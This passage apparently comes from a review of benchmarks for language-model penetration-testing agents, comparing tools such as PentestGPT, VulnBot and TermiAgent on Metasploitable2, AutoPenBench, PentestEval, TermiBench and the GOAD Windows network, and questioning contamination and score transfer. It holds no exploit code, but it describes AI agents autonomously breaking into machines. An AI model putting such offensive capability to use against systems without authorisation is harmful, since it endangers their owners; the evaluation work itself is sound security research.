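| Debian Linux | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The results suggest that PentestChain's success on Metasploitable2 does not carry over well. Even the three exploits on the second machine are doubtful. Patel and Almaiah describe one run there in detail and list three attacks that the tool prepared, including the Windows attack, which could not have worked on Linux. The table may therefore count attacks that the tool had only prepared.

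The two Windows 7 runs differed too much for their averages to represent either one. The first found 59 CVEs and led to two exploits, while the second found 29 and led to none. If the researchers are right to suspect the Windows firewall, an ordinary setting on the target was enough to prevent any exploits.

On the Debian machine, PentestChain found a remote-login service and two web servers. It linked them to seven CVEs, including one with a CVSS score of 9.8, and reported 48 minor problems such as missing security headers on web pages. Its table of attacks had no match, so it did not break in.

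Patel and Almaiah say that the tool "correctly declined" to attack, but they give no reference list of the machine's flaws or result from a human tester to support this. The zero could mean that the machine had no exploitable flaw, but it could equally mean that the tool missed one. They call the machine contemporary, although one of its web servers, Apache 2.4.51, dates from 2021. They accept that one run can't establish how the tool behaves on well-maintained systems.

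### Three broader tests

AutoPenBench, PentestEval and TermiBench (from Mai and colleagues) are all broader than Metasploitable2. They differ in how much information the tool gets at the start and in what counts as success.

| Test | Targets | What the tool knows at the start | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPenBench | 33 tasks | Often the service, its version or where to begin | Retrieving a secret string, with milestones for partial progress |
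| PentestEval | 12 web scenarios, divided into 346 tasks | A profile of the target's ports, software and web pages | Reaching the last step of a known attack |
| TermiBench | 510 machines | Only the range of network addresses | A working command session |

AutoPenBench has 22 tasks made for the test and 11 based on real CVEs, including the Heartbleed flaw. According to Patel and Almaiah, tools that worked alone did far worse on AutoPenBench than those with human help. He et al. list a later score of 72.72%, which matches 24 of the 33 tasks, for xOffense, a tool whose developers gave an open Chinese model extra training on penetration-testing material. The tasks had been public since 2024, so it is worth checking whether the training material included any of them.

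Mai and colleagues criticise AutoPenBench for giving hints that a real tester would not have and for placing only one service on each target. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to predict performance on real networks. The hints are less of a problem for a researcher who only wants to know whether a tool can exploit a flaw it has already found.

PentestEval requires longer attacks. In one scenario, a tool has to log in with a weak password before it can use a second flaw to run commands on the server. Yang and colleagues ran each tool three times on all 12 scenarios, and every language-model tool used GPT-4o. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

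| Tool | Successful runs out of 36 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PentestGPT, with human experts | 14 | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 11 | 31% |
| Simple pipeline that follows the stages in order | 11 | 31% |
| Nuclei, a conventional scanner | 4 | 11% |
| VulnBot | 2 | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 1 | 3% |

Nuclei, which contains no language model, did better than two autonomous tools that contain one. But three of its four successes came in the same scenario, where one of its templates happened to fit.

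Yang and colleagues then gave the simple pipeline the experts' answers for some stages. With the correct list of weaknesses, its success rate rose from 31% to 50%. When it was also given which weaknesses applied and which to attack next, the rate reached 67%. In the remaining third of the runs, it had this information but could not produce a working attack. Metasploitable2 would not test much of that difficulty, because ready-made attacks are available for it.

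TermiBench is the largest of the three, but its 510 machines use only 30 CVEs. Each flaw appears on 17 machines with different harmless services around it, so a tool without a working attack for one flaw will fail on all 17. The limit of seven harmless services is based on typical home computers, and a company server might run more.

Mai and colleagues report that existing tools could hardly obtain a command session on these machines. Their own tool, TermiAgent, solved more than eight times as many tasks as the earlier tools, in less than a fifth of the time and for about a tenth of the money. A large ratio is easier to achieve when the earlier tools succeed so rarely. TermiAgent also comes with its own collection of attacks, which covers 1.8 times as many flaws of the relevant type as Metasploit. As with PentestChain, some of the improvement may come from the collection rather than the model.

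### The same tools on different tests

Three tools appear in both Deng and colleagues' experiments and PentestEval, and both teams ran them with GPT-4o. Comparing the results can show whether a score on one test predicts a score on another.

| Tool | XBOW web challenges | Single machines | PentestEval | Network of five machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PentestGPT | 27% | 5 of 13 | 31% (automated) | 0 of 5 |
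| PentestAgent | 34% | 6 of 13 | 3% | 0 of 5 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 6 of 13 | 6% | 0 of 5 |

A tool's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another. VulnBot was the best of the three tools on XBOW but solved almost nothing on PentestEval, while PentestGPT went from last to first.

Different ways of counting explain only a little of this. Deng and colleagues report the best of three attempts, while Yang and colleagues report the average. But VulnBot had two successes on PentestEval, so taking the best of three there too would give it at most two of the 12 scenarios, or 17%. Gelei Deng, who led the development of PentestGPT, is an author of both studies, which is a reason for some caution about PentestGPT's good result on PentestEval.

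The tools' designs probably matter more. VulnBot allows each of its three roles only five interactions, which may be enough for a short web challenge but not for a longer attack. PentestAgent follows a fixed routine based on common types of flaw. In one PentestEval scenario, the first successful attack exposes part of the website's source code, which mentions a hidden page that runs commands. PentestAgent never used this clue, and PentestGPT used it only after several other ideas had failed.

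Success on Metasploitable2 alone can also lead readers to badly overestimate a tool. In Lovelace and colleagues' tests, the older PentestGPT solved Metasploitable2 but never finished the other two machines.

### Networks and live systems

The five-machine network in the last column is GOAD, a training environment that imitates a company's Windows network. Deng and colleagues tested five tools on it. With GPT-4o, Cochise, the tool that specializes in Windows networks, took over one machine, and the other four tools took over none. With GPT-5, Cochise took over two machines and the others took over one each.

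GPT-5 also raised the scores on single machines, where PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot each took control of seven or eight of the 13. That success carried over little to the GOAD network. Cochise was weak on the single machines but did best of the five on GOAD. If these results are typical, a company with a large Windows network would learn more from even a small test like GOAD than from tests on many single machines.

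PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues' newer tool, took over 12 of the 13 single machines and four of the five on the GOAD network. It drops unpromising lines of attack and stores its findings outside the model's conversation, so it is less likely to forget a password. Metasploitable2 does little to test these features. The evidence from GOAD is limited, though, because it is one network and each of its five machines accounts for 20 percentage points. People have published partial guides to GOAD, so contamination is possible there too.

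Results from live systems are harder to turn into scores. Lee and colleagues mention that an automated tool from XBOW, the company behind the web challenges, topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, where companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. This is good evidence that such tools can find flaws that matter to companies. But the leaderboard does not show how many systems the tool tried without finding anything, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

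### What old results say about current models

The highest reported success rates in this field have fallen. He et al. averaged them across tests and got 30% for 2023, 25% for 2024 and under 15% for 2025 and 2026. The 2023 figure comes from a single test. Models improved greatly over those years, so the decline must reflect harder tests.

Low scores from older models therefore may not hold for newer ones. In PentestEval, every language-model tool tested on full attacks used GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newest model tested on separate stages was GPT-OSS-120b, from August 2025. The 31% success rate shows that the tasks were hard for those tools, but not that they are still hard. In Deng and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised every tool's XBOW score.

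Newer models can also sustain much longer attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's network test, and other models have since overtaken it.

On Metasploitable2, Lovelace and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, than the other teams did. They counted any way in as success, so their result doesn't measure coverage and can't be compared with PenHeal's 57%. A comparable figure for a current frontier model would require a full reference list, several runs, and logs that show whether the tool had looked up the answers.
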